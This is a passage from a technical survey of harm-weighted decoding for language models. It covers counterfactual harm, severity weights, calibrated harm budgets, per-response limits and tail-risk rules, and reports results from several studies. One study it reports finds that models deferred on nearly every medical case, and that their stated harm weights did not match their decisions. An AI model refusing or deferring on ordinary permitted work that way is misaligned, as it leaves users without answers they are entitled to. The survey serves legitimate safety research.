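A decoder that averages over states could in principle avoid this restriction if each state specified what would happen to the user after every possible answer, including the default. The harm-penalized utility would then be an ordinary table of values u(h, s). But assigning probabilities to those states would require a causal model of what the user would do with each answer and with no answer.

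### Objections to the counterfactual account

Nobody can observe the same patient both treated and untreated. *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* (2025) calls this the main limitation of losses that depend on both outcomes, although such losses can express preferences that ordinary losses can't. In the disease example, a perfect trial would show 50% survival without treatment and 80% with it. These results fit a treatment that kills no one who would have lived without it, and also one that kills 20 such people for every 100 treated.

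Richens and colleagues suggest using the upper limit when the causal model is unknown. This is cautious, but it gives both treatments a harm of 20 per 100 and so loses the distinction that motivated the definition. The doctors prefer treatment 1 because they know how each drug works, which they couldn't learn from survival rates alone.

Others object to the goal itself. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call counterfactual treatment decisions "dangerously misguided" and defend standard decision theory, which considers only the outcomes that actually follow. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on harm in personalized medicine*, point out that when the outcome is death, a counterfactual policy will in general let more people die. Suppose treatment 2 cured 82% of patients and killed 18%. Half of those it killed would have lived without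 treatment, so its harm is 9 per 100. With λ = 1 it scores 82 − 9 = 73, so the policy chooses treatment 1, which scores 80, and two more patients per 100 die. Someone who thinks that killing is worse than failing to save may accept this, but a health service that wants to save as many people as possible shouldn't.

Rankings can also go in circles. *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument* (2025) shows that this can happen when outcomes have more than two levels. Imagine three equally common types of patient, with the following results on a scale where 3 is best:

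| Treatment | Type 1 | Type 2 | Type 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| B | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Switching from B to A makes a third of patients worse off, while switching from A to B makes two thirds worse off, so A looks less harmful than B. By the same measure, B looks less harmful than C, and C looks less harmful than A. Comparing every option with one fixed default avoids this cycle, but it makes the choice of default even more important.

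Under the basic definition, an action also does no harm if its result would have happened anyway. If a model gives someone dangerous instructions that they would have found online a minute later, the answer leaves them no worse off than no answer would have. Richens and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which one thief robs a man just before another would have. They solve it by measuring only the first thief's direct effect and ignoring that the robbery kept the second thief away. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, instead ask whether the action actually caused an outcome below some default level of utility, even if something else would have caused it otherwise. Richens and colleagues reply that this definition counts too much as harm, such as an officer's failure to attempt a rescue that was certain to fail.

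Sarvet and Stensrud argue in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) that people who accept counterfactual definitions of harm and people who reject them will make equivalent decisions in uncontroversial settings, so the dispute may matter less in everyday cases. For an ordinary medical question, a designer could start with a simple table of outcomes that includes the harm of giving no advice. A counterfactual penalty is worth adding only if harm the system causes should count for more than harm it fails to prevent, and if a credible causal model exists.

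### What severity weights have changed in experiments

*Beyond Information Seeking* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses severity weights to decide which question a medical assistant should ask next. The penalty for missing a disease is 1 + 2s, where s runs from 0 for the mildest disease to 1 for the most severe, and the penalty for abstaining from a diagnosis is 0.5. Suppose only two diseases remain possible, and one of them has the highest severity. Diagnosing the milder one is better than abstaining only if the chance of the severe one is below one in six, since 3 × 1/6 = 0.5. If the disease that might be missed were one of the mildest instead, the threshold would be one in two.

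For each possible question, a program calculates how much asking it would reduce the expected loss, averaged over the answers the patient might give. Li and colleagues trained a language model with 4 billion parameters to ask the question with the largest average reduction, while a separate classifier made the diagnosis. They compared this model with others trained to reduce uncertainty or expected errors without regard to severity. The table shows results from one training run, tested on 1,000 synthetic patients, 667 of whom had a severe condition.

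| Aim of the questions | Accuracy | Severe conditions missed | Questions per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduce uncertainty | 91.1% | 43 of 667 | 2.2 |
| Reduce errors, all weighted equally | 91.3% | 46 of 667 | 2.5 |
| Reduce errors, weighted by severity | 93.1% | 29 of 667 | 2.3 |

The control in the middle row, which minimized expected errors without severity weights, missed slightly more severe conditions than the uncertainty method did, so the improvement came from the weights. Over three training runs, the average miss rate was 6.45% with the uncertainty method and 4.55% with severity weights, though in one run the difference could have been chance. The benefit also depended on having enough questions. When both methods could ask only one, severity weighting missed more severe conditions than the uncertainty method, 38.5% compared with 37.0%. The study covered just nine conditions,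 and two thirds of the patients had a severe one, which may be why overall accuracy also rose.

Li and Yu's penalty for serious errors had a more visible drawback. On chest X-rays from a COVID-19 dataset, the penalty reduced the share of abnormal cases for which the system recommended no action from 4.68% to 0.54%. But the average loss over all cases, calculated from the loss table, tripled from 0.391 to 1.181, though this was still well below the 2.935 from always choosing the safe action. The method multiplies the penalty by the classifier's probability that the case is severe, so the penalty has little effect when the classifier wrongly assigns a severe case a low probability.

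The study also shows that a record without errors proves little about rare harms. The skin-image data included 42 cases of one cancer, none with a serious error. Even in a single test planned in advance, that result would be compatible with a true error rate of almost 7%. After correcting for the many policies and groups they tested, Li and Yu could rule out only rates above 21.6%.

Weighting by harm doesn't always make a system answer less. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026), in *Adapt or Calibrate?*, studied how many answers about medical images a hospital could accept without review. They sorted 41 types of question into three levels of harm and weighted errors at those levels by 1, 3 and 9. They calculated the largest share of the work, weighted the same way, that could go unreviewed with an error rate of at most 20%. The table shows the results for BICR, the confidence estimation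 method that allowed the largest share on SLAKE.

| Dataset | Unreviewed, equal weights | Unreviewed, weights 1, 3, 9 | Accuracy, low-harm questions | Accuracy, high-harm questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLAKE | 34.6% | 19.9% | 79.3% | 43.3% |
| GMAI-MMBench | 4.5% | 7.7% | 38.1% | 50.4% |

On SLAKE, the models were worst at the questions where errors mattered most, so weighting by harm cut the acceptable share by almost half. On GMAI-MMBench, they were better at diagnosing disease than at judging image quality, and the weights raised the share. These are best-case figures, calculated using the correct answers. A language model drafted the harm levels and no clinician validated them. The levels apply to whole types of question, so overlooking a tumor gets the same weight as reporting one that isn't there.

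None of these studies tested MBR decoding with a harm-weighted utility, and there seems to be no published test of it. NOHARM comes closest, because in some of its experiments one model merged answers from others. This raised scores when a strong model did the merging, but the procedure didn't calculate an expected utility. Daheim and colleagues, who combined several models in MBR decoding, state that their methods can't guarantee that outputs will be harmless. Severity weights can change decisions in the intended direction, but there is no direct evidence that they would do so when a decoder chooses among sampled answers.

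### Whether a model could supply its own weights

Language models already make choices that involve harm, so it might be possible to infer from those choices how heavily they weigh each harm. If a model diagnoses an illness once the illness's probability passes 10%, it acts as though missing the illness were nine times as bad as a false alarm. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) applied this reasoning to four medical tasks: detecting heart disease, detecting diabetes, diagnosing feverish children, and diagnosing crying infants.

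They asked each model for the probability of illness and, separately, for a decision to diagnose illness, rule it out or defer. They then fitted costs for false alarms, missed illnesses and deferrals, assuming that the model picks action a with a probability proportional to

exp(−expected cost of a)

Only the ratios between the penalties are meaningful, because their overall scale depends on how random the choices are. The models were GPT-5 in two settings, DeepSeek R1 and Llama 4 Scout, all released in 2025.

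The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of each model's decisions. The costs the models stated themselves matched only 24% to 58% and often exaggerated how much worse a missed illness was than a false alarm. The comparison favors the fitted costs because Yamin and colleagues derived them from the same decisions. Even so, asking a model for its harm weights is an unreliable way to predict its decisions.

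The fitted penalties weren't stable either. In some tasks the models deferred almost every time, which implies a near-zero penalty for deferring. A decoder using those penalties would rarely answer. When the prompt included a probability of illness, even one the model had given earlier, the models became more decisive and the implied penalty for deferring rose. A penalty fitted to one prompt might therefore not apply to another.

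Telling the models which utility weights to use only partly worked. The implied ratios usually moved toward the requested ones, but some fell short, some overshot and some moved the wrong way. This is a reason to keep the weights in a separate program, which applies them as specified.

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) proves that an AI system's behavior does not determine how harmful its decisions are according to its own internal model of the world. Two such models can produce identical behavior but differ on what would have happened if the system had decided differently. Fitted costs can show how a system trades false alarms against missed illnesses in familiar cases, but not whether its internal model treats a bad outcome as harm the system caused.

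Even perfectly measured preferences would be the wrong source of weights for a decoder meant to correct them, because the decoder would undervalue whatever the model undervalues. The measured preferences are more useful as a check. If a model's choices imply that a missed illness is barely worse than a false alarm, and doctors consider it twenty times worse, comparing the two shows which decisions need a different weight.

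## Setting the price of harm: penalties, budgets and hard limits

A designer may find it easier to decide how much harm is tolerable than how much benefit would make up for one unit of it. Instead of choosing a harm weight, they can set a budget for average harm and calculate the weight that keeps within it. They can also set a limit that each response has to meet, which can lead to the opposite choice from a budget.

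Suppose users ask two questions equally often, and the decoder can give each either a detailed answer or a careful one. The numbers are invented.

| Question | Answer | Benefit | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Detailed | 9 | 4 |
| A | Careful | 4 | 0 |
| B | Detailed | 5 | 2 |
| B | Careful | 4 | 0 |

With a fixed penalty of 1 per unit of harm, the decoder returns the detailed answer to A, which scores 5 against 4, and the careful answer to B, which scores 4 against 3. A budget that allows an average harm of 2 gives the same result, because the whole budget goes to question A, where allowing harm brings the most benefit. A limit of 2 on each response reverses both choices. It rules out the detailed answer to A, however helpful, and allows the detailed answer to B, whose harm no longer counts against it.

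Any penalty between 0.5 and 1.25 stays within the budget here without giving up more benefit than necessary. With thousands of prompts, a program has to search for the right penalty.

### From a budget to a harm weight

*Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) describes such a search. A reward model scores how helpful each response y to a prompt x is, r(x, y), and a cost model scores how harmful it is, c(x, y). The goal is to

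maximize E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀), subject to E[c(x, y)] ≤ τ

Here E is the average over prompts and responses, π is the distribution of responses after selection, π₀ is the model's original distribution, and τ is the harm budget. The KL divergence, weighted by β, keeps responses close to what the model would normally write, which limits how far selection can exploit errors in the reward model.

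The method moves the constraint into the objective by charging a price, λ, for each unit of cost above the budget:

E[r(x, y)] − β × KL(π, π₀) − λ × (E[c(x, y)] − τ)

For any given λ, the term λτ is a constant and can't affect which response wins. What remains is an ordinary score for each response, r − λc. In this score λ is the harm weight itself, not the harm aversion for which Richens and colleagues used the same letter. The best distribution multiplies the original probability of each response by a factor that grows with its score:

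π(y | x) is proportional to π₀(y | x) × exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β)

Raising λ never increases the expected cost. In best-of-N with a fixed set of candidates, if the decoder picks response 1 at one value of λ and response 2 at a higher value, the increase must have lowered response 1's score more, so response 2 has the lower cost. For the distribution above, the expected cost falls as λ rises, at a rate equal to the variance of the cost among the responses to a prompt, averaged over prompts and divided by β. If all the responses to a prompt are equally harmful, changing λ has no effect for that prompt.

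This makes λ easy to find by binary search. If the expected cost is within budget at λ = 0, no penalty is needed. Otherwise, the program tries the middle of a range of values, moves to the upper half if the cost is over budget or the lower half if it is under, and repeats. Chittepu and colleagues generated 20 responses to each of 2,000 calibration prompts and reweighted them for every λ they tried, so the search required no new text. They repeated the search on 10,000 random resamples of the prompts and, to be cautious, used the 97.5th percentile of the resulting λ values. All of this took about two minutes.

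They also prove that the estimated λ approaches the ideal one as the numbers of prompts and responses grow, but the bound is very loose. If rewards and costs lie between −1 and 1, and β and the largest λ considered are both 1, the theorem applies only with more than nine million responses per prompt. The evidence that 20 responses are enough comes from the experiments.

### What the calibrated weight changed

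Those experiments used best-of-20 with two small models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen-2.5-3B, and with reward and cost models trained on BeaverTails, a dataset of human judgments about which of two responses is more helpful and which is more harmful. A cost score learned from such comparisons doesn't correspond to a definite amount of harm. The budgets, −4 for Llama and 0.8 for Qwen, were based on the cost scores each model's responses already received.

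The table shows the results for Llama with different budgets.

| Budget | Calibrated λ | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| −3.00 | 0 | −3.50 |
| −3.50 | 0.07 | −3.64 |
| −4.00 | 0.61 | −4.13 |
| −4.25 | 1.66 | −4.38 |
| −4.50 | 17.37 | −4.52 |
| −5.00 | none found | – |

The average cost met every budget for which a λ existed. But tightening the budget from −4.25 to −4.50 required a λ ten times as large and reduced the average cost by only 0.14. At −5 no λ was large enough, because selection can only choose among responses the model generates.

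Chittepu and colleagues compared methods on 1,024 test prompts, using a separate pair of reward and cost models to score the responses. With the penalty at its calibrated weight of 0.6, best-of-20 balanced helpfulness and safety better than any other method that left the model unchanged. Without a penalty, its responses were highly harmful, and a weight of 2 made them less helpful for little gain in safety. Safe RLHF, which fine-tunes the model under the same kind of constraint on average cost, did better than best-of-20.

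When GPT-4o-mini graded the same responses, changing the harm weight made almost no difference to its ratings of helpfulness or harmlessness. Chittepu and colleagues think GPT-4o-mini was rating general quality, because its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, compared with 0.13 for the specialized graders. That is plausible, but the same pattern would appear if the penalty had mostly changed features that affect only the scores from models trained to measure harm. The study had no human ratings to help distinguish between these explanations.

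### What an average can hide

A budget of −4 allows 99 responses with a cost of −4.2 and one with a cost of +10, because the average is −4.06. Maximizing reward can even encourage this by concentrating harm where it brings the most benefit, as with question A. Chittepu and colleagues acknowledge that a constraint on expected cost can miss rare but severe failures. Conditional value at risk (CVaR) addresses that weakness by averaging over only the worst cases.

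The average also depends on which prompts people send. Suppose that, at the calibrated λ, responses to risky prompts have an average cost of 2 and responses to ordinary ones have an average cost of −4. If 10% of the calibration prompts are risky, the overall average is −3.4. If 30% of the prompts in deployment are risky, it rises to −2.2, even though the decoder hasn't changed. If deployment had fewer risky prompts than calibration, λ would be stricter than necessary.

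Taking a high percentile of λ gives only limited protection. Resampling the same 2,000 prompts shows how much λ varies by chance, but it can't account for kinds of requests that are missing from the set. Chittepu and colleagues describe the step as a practical safeguard without a theoretical guarantee. They also advise using at least as many candidates in deployment as in calibration, since the calibrated weight would be too harsh for a smaller set.

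### A penalty that starts at a limit

In *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues, 2025), best-of-N penalizes only the harm above a limit d. It returns the candidate with the highest value of

r(x, y) − λ × max(c(x, y) − d, 0)

A response below the limit gains nothing by being even safer, but above the limit a large enough λ outweighs any reward. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and R and at least one candidate is within the limit, so its score is at least 0. A candidate that exceeds the limit by more than ε scores less than R − λε. If λ is at least R/ε, its score is below 0 and it can't win. For rewards up to 10 and a tolerance of 0.1, λ has to be at least 100. The paper uses the same formula for rewards that may be negative, but its proof doesn't cover them, and λ would have to be twice as large.

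Unlike a budget for average harm, this guarantee applies to each response, but it fails if every candidate is over the limit. If 90% of a model's responses to a prompt are too harmful, ten samples will all be too harmful about 35% of the time, and the decoder will still return one of them. Adding a standard refusal to the candidates would prevent this, as long as the cost model rates the refusal as safe.

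Pandit and colleagues tested the rule on 80 prompts with ten candidates each. A human expert judged 76 of the selected responses safe and 73 helpful. For a model trained with Safe RLHF, the expert judged 49 safe and 76 helpful. The two models had different safety training, so the comparison is weak evidence about the selection rule.

A strict limit also depends heavily on the cost model. It rules out any very helpful answer that the cost model wrongly flags, while a moderate penalty may still allow that answer to be chosen. In one test, the Safe RLHF cost model rated 422 of 466 safe responses as unsafe. Pandit and colleagues trained their own cost model on the same data, using labels for individual responses instead of comparisons. Their model wrongly flagged only 22 safe responses, but it missed 8 of 534 unsafe ones, while the Safe RLHF model missed none. When they used a fixed λ of 30 to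 train a language model, all its responses stayed within the limit, but many safe ones became less helpful.

### Tracking the budget during generation

Best-of-N checks a response only when it is complete. Ji, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time*, apply the limit while the model is writing. Their method, InferenceGuard, starts each response with a safety budget d and subtracts the cost of each new token:

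zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cost of token t) / γ, with z₀ = d

Here z is the remaining budget. The discount factor γ, 0.999 in the experiments, gives later costs slightly less weight. If z falls to zero or below, the response's penalty is infinite in the theory and very large in practice. The theory assumes that costs are never negative, so a response that goes over budget can't get back under it.

The program samples 128 continuations of 32 tokens at a time and keeps the best quarter. A small additional network, called a critic, uses the language model's internal state to predict whether the budget will last to the end and how helpful the finished response will be. If no continuation looks safe, the program samples again and blocks the tokens that failed at each position. If the second attempt also fails, it proceeds with the continuations it has.

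Ji and colleagues prove that if some way of choosing tokens has a finite expected cost even with the infinite penalty, then the best way stays within budget almost surely, meaning with probability 1, because any nonzero chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected cost infinite. Unlike a budget on the average cost, this guarantee covers every response. But the theorem assumes a perfect search, whereas InferenceGuard examines a limited number of continuations and uses a finite penalty. The cost model also violates the theorem's assumption that costs aren't negative, since many of the average costs in the results are below zero.

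The table shows how often responses stayed within the budget on PKU-SafeRLHF, a standard set of safety prompts, and how long each took. Unlike Alpaca-7B, Beaver-7B had safety training.

| Method | Alpaca, within budget | Alpaca, time | Beaver, within budget | Beaver, time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 29.5% | 1.1 s | 75.9% | 1.2 s |
| Best-of-200, fixed penalty | 54.2% | 58 s | 85.8% | 58 s |
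| Best-of-200, limit per response | 60.1% | 58 s | 97.8% | 58 s |
| InferenceGuard with critic | 91.0% | 71 s | 100% | 39 s |

In the two best-of-200 rows, the fixed penalty led to a lower average cost on Alpaca than the limit did (−0.72 compared with 0.67), but fewer responses stayed within budget. A fixed penalty favors safer versions of responses that are already safe, which lowers the average cost without bringing more responses within budget. The fixed penalty also reduced the average reward from 7.5 to 5.3.

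The 100% figure means that no response exceeded the limit according to the cost model. The same model guided the search, so any harm it misses would go undetected both during the search and in the results. Responses can also stay within the limit without being usable. Another method, which chose each token for its low cost, kept 98.4% of Beaver's responses within budget, but their average reward was 0.01, compared with 5.8 for ordinary sampling, and the published examples are barely coherent. InferenceGuard avoided this problem, with an average reward of 10.3. Ji and colleagues left jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around safety measures, for future work.

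### Thresholds tested against labeled cases

A designer who doesn't trust a model's scores can test the threshold directly. *Calibration and Risk-Budgeted Decisions with System One Models* (Messoudi and Mansar, 2026) does this for yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to allow a prompt, using fast models that return a score instead of text. The budget limits the share of allowed inputs that are unsafe.

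A program tests a fixed list of thresholds in order on labeled examples and stops at the first one that fails. A threshold passes if it lets through so few unsafe inputs that a result this good would have at most a 10% chance of occurring if the true rate were over budget. The system uses the most permissive threshold that passed. If none passed, it blocks everything.

The study covered 282 combinations of model, dataset and error budget, though not every rule gave a measurable error rate in each. Treating the scores as true probabilities exceeded the budget in 42.0% of the measurable cases. Choosing a threshold that met the budget on the calibration examples, without a statistical test, exceeded it in 51.7%. Thresholds that passed a statistical test exceeded it in 7.8%, by at most 3.5 percentage points. But no threshold passed in 129 of the 282 combinations, including 37 of the 47 pairs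 of model and dataset with a 5% budget.

Strict budgets need a lot of data. Even if the labeled examples contain no errors, a budget of 5% requires at least 45 allowed examples, and a budget of 0.1% requires at least 2,302. The guarantee also assumes that deployment inputs resemble the calibration examples, and it treats all unsafe inputs as equally bad.

The method could decide whether to release the text a decoder has selected, though it doesn't choose between candidate texts. The labeled examples would then also have to be answers selected by the decoder, because selection changes what kind of answer is tested against the threshold.

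### Preferences in training or at the decision

All these decoding methods apply the designer's preferences after training. Gans (2026), in *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, gives a general argument for doing so. Suppose a model estimates the probability q that a drug combination is dangerous. If a false alarm costs f and a missed danger costs m, the best rule is to warn whenever

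q ≥ f / (f + m)

A developer could instead build these penalties into training by giving more weight to errors on dangerous cases. If the model learned the same things either way, the decisions would be the same. The weighted model would output a higher number for each q, and warning whenever that number exceeded one half would match the rule above.

A model with limited data and capacity can't learn every distinction, and the weights placed on errors in training affect which ones it learns. Suppose half of all combinations have a 2% chance of being dangerous and half have a 20% chance. If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a missed danger a loss of 9, the system should warn when the chance of danger is above 10%. A model that can tell the groups apart warns only about the riskier half, and the average loss is 0.49. If weighted training has led the model to treat them as one group with an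 11% chance, the system warns about everything and the average loss is 0.89. Changing the threshold later can't separate the groups, because the model gives every combination the same probability.

Gans proves that, under certain conditions, training a model without preferences is at least as good as training it with them, for every decision that depends on the same yes-or-no fact. The designer can then change the harm weight without retraining. One condition is that building in preferences reduces the benefit of learning fine distinctions. Gans calculates that a common form of weighted training meets this condition only if neither weight is above 1. Weighting safe cases at 1 and dangerous cases at 9 violates it, and the model might then learn more instead of less. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to this obvious way of making a model more sensitive to danger.

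Gans also allows for exceptions. People who find it hard to turn a probability into a decision may be better off with a model that has the preferences built in, though this hardly applies to a decoder, which can compute a threshold instantly. Training on human feedback can also help when its objective is stable and matches what users need. But Nakkiran and colleagues found that preference training can damage calibration, which supports keeping preferences out of any model that supplies probabilities.

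The evidence favors safety training for the language model that writes the candidates. Safe RLHF beat every selection method that Chittepu and colleagues tried. In Ji and colleagues' experiments, a single sample from safety-trained Beaver took 1.2 seconds and was within budget 75.9% of the time. Selecting from 500 Alpaca samples with a limit on each response took 145 seconds and was within budget only 65.7% of the time. Safety training also has an effect when someone runs the model without the decoder.

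Training depends on the cost model, just as selection does. Pandit and colleagues trained four versions of a model, using either the original Safe RLHF cost model or their new one, and either the original training objective or a new one. Human evaluators judged 64.0% of the responses safe when both parts were original, 70.3% when only the objective was new, 75.3% when only the cost model was new, and 93.6% when both were new.

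The two positions are compatible if a safety-trained model writes the candidates and a separate model, trained only for accuracy, estimates how likely each danger is. The decoder then applies the harm weight.

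## Rare and severe harm: tail averages, worst-case rules and abstention

Maximizing expected utility can favor an answer with a small chance of disaster, because gains in the ordinary cases make up for the loss in the bad one. Suppose a decoder has two candidate answers and there are ten equally likely states. Answer A has a utility of 10 in nine states and −50 in the tenth, while answer B has a utility of 3.5 in all ten. A's expected utility is (9 × 10 − 50) / 10 = 4, which is higher than B's 3.5, so the Bayes decision is A.

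If the −50 already reflects how bad the disaster is, standard decision theory gives no further reason to avoid A. If it understates the disaster, the simplest fix is a larger penalty, and any penalty worse than −55 makes B the better answer. A different decision rule is more appealing when nobody knows the right penalty to within a factor of two, or when the designer thinks that small gains for nine users can't make up for a severe injury to the tenth.

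### Averages over the worst cases

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) at level α is the average utility over the worst share α of cases. For A, the worst 10% of cases is the disaster state, so its CVaR at 10% is −50. B's is 3.5, and the rule picks B. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, give a general formula:

CVaR_α = the maximum over η of { η − (1/α) × E[max(η − Z, 0)] }

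Z is the uncertain utility and η is a threshold. The formula takes the average amount by which Z falls short of η, divides it by α and subtracts the result from η. The maximum occurs when η is the cutoff for the worst share α of outcomes. For A, this maximum is 10 − 6/α when α is at least 10%. It stays below 3.5 until α reaches 92%, so in this example a slight emphasis on bad cases changes the decision.

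Many papers, including this one, also define CVaR more simply as the average of all outcomes at or below the cut-off. The result can be far off when outcomes tie at the cut-off. At α = 20%, the cut-off for A is 10, and every state is at or below it, so the simpler definition gives the ordinary mean, 4. The correct value is −20, the average of one disaster and one success. Ties are common when a judge grades answers in whole numbers.

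Value-at-risk is a different measure from CVaR, despite the similar name. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, defines it as the highest utility that an action reaches with a probability of at least 1 − α. At a level of 15%, A's value-at-risk is 10, and it would still be 10 if the disaster had a utility of −5,000. A's CVaR at the same level would fall from −30 to −3,330.

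The worst-case rule, or minmax rule, ignores probabilities once a state counts as plausible:

best answer = the h that maximizes the minimum of u(h, s) over all s in C

C is the set of plausible states. The table compares the rules on the two answers.

| Rule | A | B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility | 4 | 3.5 | A |
| CVaR at 50% | −2 | 3.5 | B |
| CVaR at 10% | −50 | 3.5 | B |
| Value-at-risk at 15% | 10 | 3.5 | A |
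| Worst case, all ten states | −50 | 3.5 | B |
| Worst case, disaster state left out | 10 | 3.5 | A |

The last two rows differ only in what C contains. One way to choose C is conformal prediction, which uses labeled cases to set a cut-off so that C contains the true state with a probability of at least 1 − α, such as 95%. Whenever C contains the true state, the chosen answer's utility is at least as high as its worst case in C. Simeone proves that this lower bound therefore holds with a probability of at least 1 − α.

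This guarantee concerns value-at-risk, so it has the same weakness and sets no limit on the damage when the true state is outside C. Simeone also shows that when C is chosen to maximize the guaranteed utility, the worst-case rule picks the answer with the best value-at-risk. With the ten states above and α = 10%, C may omit one state, and omitting the disaster gives the highest guaranteed utility. The worst-case rule then returns A. To protect against a rare and severe harm, a designer has to keep that state in C however unlikely it is.

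Conformal prediction also guarantees coverage only on average over inputs. The prediction sets can contain the true state for 95% of patients overall and still miss it for most patients with an unusual condition.

### Tails over raters instead of states

The worst cases don't have to be states of the world. Zou, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *DARC*, apply the idea to people who rate the same response differently. Their rule selects the candidate with the highest entropic value:

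V = −(1/β) × ln E[exp(−βR)]

R is a rater's satisfaction. The exponential gives low ratings extra weight, and this extra weight grows with β. If the ten states in the example were ten raters, A's entropic value would be 2.1 at β = 0.01, and B's would still be 3.5. Zou and colleagues point out that maximizing V is the same as maximizing the expected value of −exp(−βR). A designer can therefore express some kinds of risk aversion by reshaping the utility function, without changing the Bayes rule.

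DARC can also cap the gap between a candidate's mean and its entropic value. If every candidate exceeds the cap, the method drops the cap and considers all of them, whereas a safer rule would refuse to answer. Deployed systems seldom have several human ratings for each candidate, so DARC estimates disagreement from how much a reward model's scores vary under small perturbations. Zou and colleagues report less disagreement and better results in the tail, with competitive average quality. But disagreement is a poor proxy for harm, because the gap is zero when every rater gives the same high score to an answer that endangers someone else.

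### What 64 samples can miss

A rule can take account of a dangerous state only if that state enters the calculation. If the decoder learns about states by sampling, it will usually miss a rare one. A state with a probability of 1 in 1,000 is absent from 64 independent samples with a probability of

0.999⁶⁴ ≈ 0.94

Switching from the mean to CVaR doesn't help, because CVaR at 10% would average roughly the six worst samples, and 94% of the time none of them would contain the hazard.

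Finding no hazard in 64 samples also does not prove that the hazard is rare. A state with probability p is missing from all 64 with probability (1 − p)⁶⁴, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 4.6%. At 95% confidence, the samples are therefore compatible with a hazard that occurs in one case in 22. A decoder would need 2,995 samples for a 95% chance of seeing a one-in-a-thousand state at least once, and many more to estimate its probability precisely.

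Rare harm is less of a problem when it comes from the candidates themselves. If the model writes a particular harmful answer once in a thousand samples, 94% of sets of 64 candidates won't include it, and the decoder then can't return it. It is harder to guard against hazards in the world that the sampled texts don't mention, such as an allergy that makes a usually harmless recommendation deadly.

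A scorer with information about such a hazard can account for it even if no sample mentions it. Suppose a drug causes a severe reaction in 1 patient in 1,000, and the reaction has a utility of −5,000. The scorer can subtract 5 from the expected utility of every answer that recommends the drug. The probability has to come from another source, such as clinical data, and any error in it carries over into the expected utilities used to choose an answer. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the correct deduction would be 0.5. The worst-case rule needs no probability, but someone still has to include the reaction in the list of states.

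### Why worst-case selection favored generic replies

Daheim and Gurevych compared the worst-case rule with the Bayes rule in tutoring and peer review. For tutoring, a 7-billion-parameter model trained as a mathematics tutor wrote 32 candidate replies to each student. The unknown state was the strategy a teacher would use next: focusing the student on part of the problem, asking a probing question, making a generic remark, or giving the solution. A language-model judge rated every reply under every strategy, both on teaching quality and on fit with the strategy. A different model, trained to recognize good tutoring, graded the replies each rule selected.

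| Rule | Reward | Win rate against a random sample | Win rate against the human teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random sample | 0.858 | – | 71.6% |
| Bayes rule, all strategies | 0.892 | 54.3% | 75.4% |
| Bayes rule, plausible strategies only | 0.892 | 54.3% | 75.2% |
| Worst-case rule | 0.809 | 39.3% | 62.2% |

The worst-case rule did worse than choosing a reply at random. Its set of plausible strategies, built by conformal prediction with a 95% target, contained about three of the four strategies on average (77%). More than half the time, the set included telling the solution and generic remarks, which have the lowest utilities because they are often poor teaching. The worst case therefore usually came from one of those two strategies, and the rule selected the reply that would do best if that strategy were right.

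For example, suppose a probing question is rated 5 if probing is the right strategy and 1 if telling is, while a bland reply is rated 3 and 2 in the same two cases. If probing has a 90% probability of being right, the question has an expected rating of 4.6 and the bland reply 2.9. The worst-case rule compares only their lowest ratings, 1 and 2, so it chooses the bland reply. It would do the same if telling had a probability of only 1%, as long as telling remained in the set.

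Results for peer review were more mixed. Three general-purpose models each wrote 64 reviews of every paper, and the unknown state was the score the paper deserved. A separate model graded the selected reviews from 1 to 4 on four criteria. For papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference, Mistral's reviews averaged 1.92 for actionable advice when chosen at random, 2.26 when chosen by the Bayes rule and 2.13 when chosen by the worst-case rule. With Qwen3 as the reviewer, the worst-case rule scored highest of all the methods on the other three criteria. On verifiability, for example, it averaged 2.96, compared with 2.88 for the Bayes rule.

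Daheim and Gurevych then increased the number of Mistral's candidate reviews from 16 to 192. Quality rose steadily under the Bayes rule and tended to fall under the worst-case rule. They suggest, but did not test, that the sets of plausible scores were too wide, containing 64% of all possible scores on average. Overly wide sets would explain the decline, because with more candidates the worst-case rule can find a review better suited to the least favorable score in the set, even if the paper almost certainly deserves a different score. The chosen review then fits the likely scores less well.

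These grades measure quality, and a poor teaching strategy doesn't endanger anyone, but a decoder meant to prevent harm would face the same difficulty. If its set of states always included "this user is in crisis", it would answer a homework question as if the user were in crisis. Removing unlikely states would prevent this, but it would also remove the rare hazards the rule was meant to guard against. A designer could select states by both probability and severity, but that brings back most of the expected-utility calculation.

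The sets' coverage guarantee also weakens when experts disagree about the true state, as teachers and reviewers do. For data with several labels, Daheim and Gurevych used a version of conformal prediction that allows for them. It guarantees only 1 − 2α coverage, or 90% for a 95% target, although actual coverage is often closer to the target.

### Training against the worst cases

Fine-tuning can build the same aversion to bad cases into the model. In *Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues (2025) have the model respond to a batch of prompts in each round and score the responses with a reward model. The first rounds train on the whole batch so that there are good examples to reinforce. Later rounds train only on the lowest-scoring responses.

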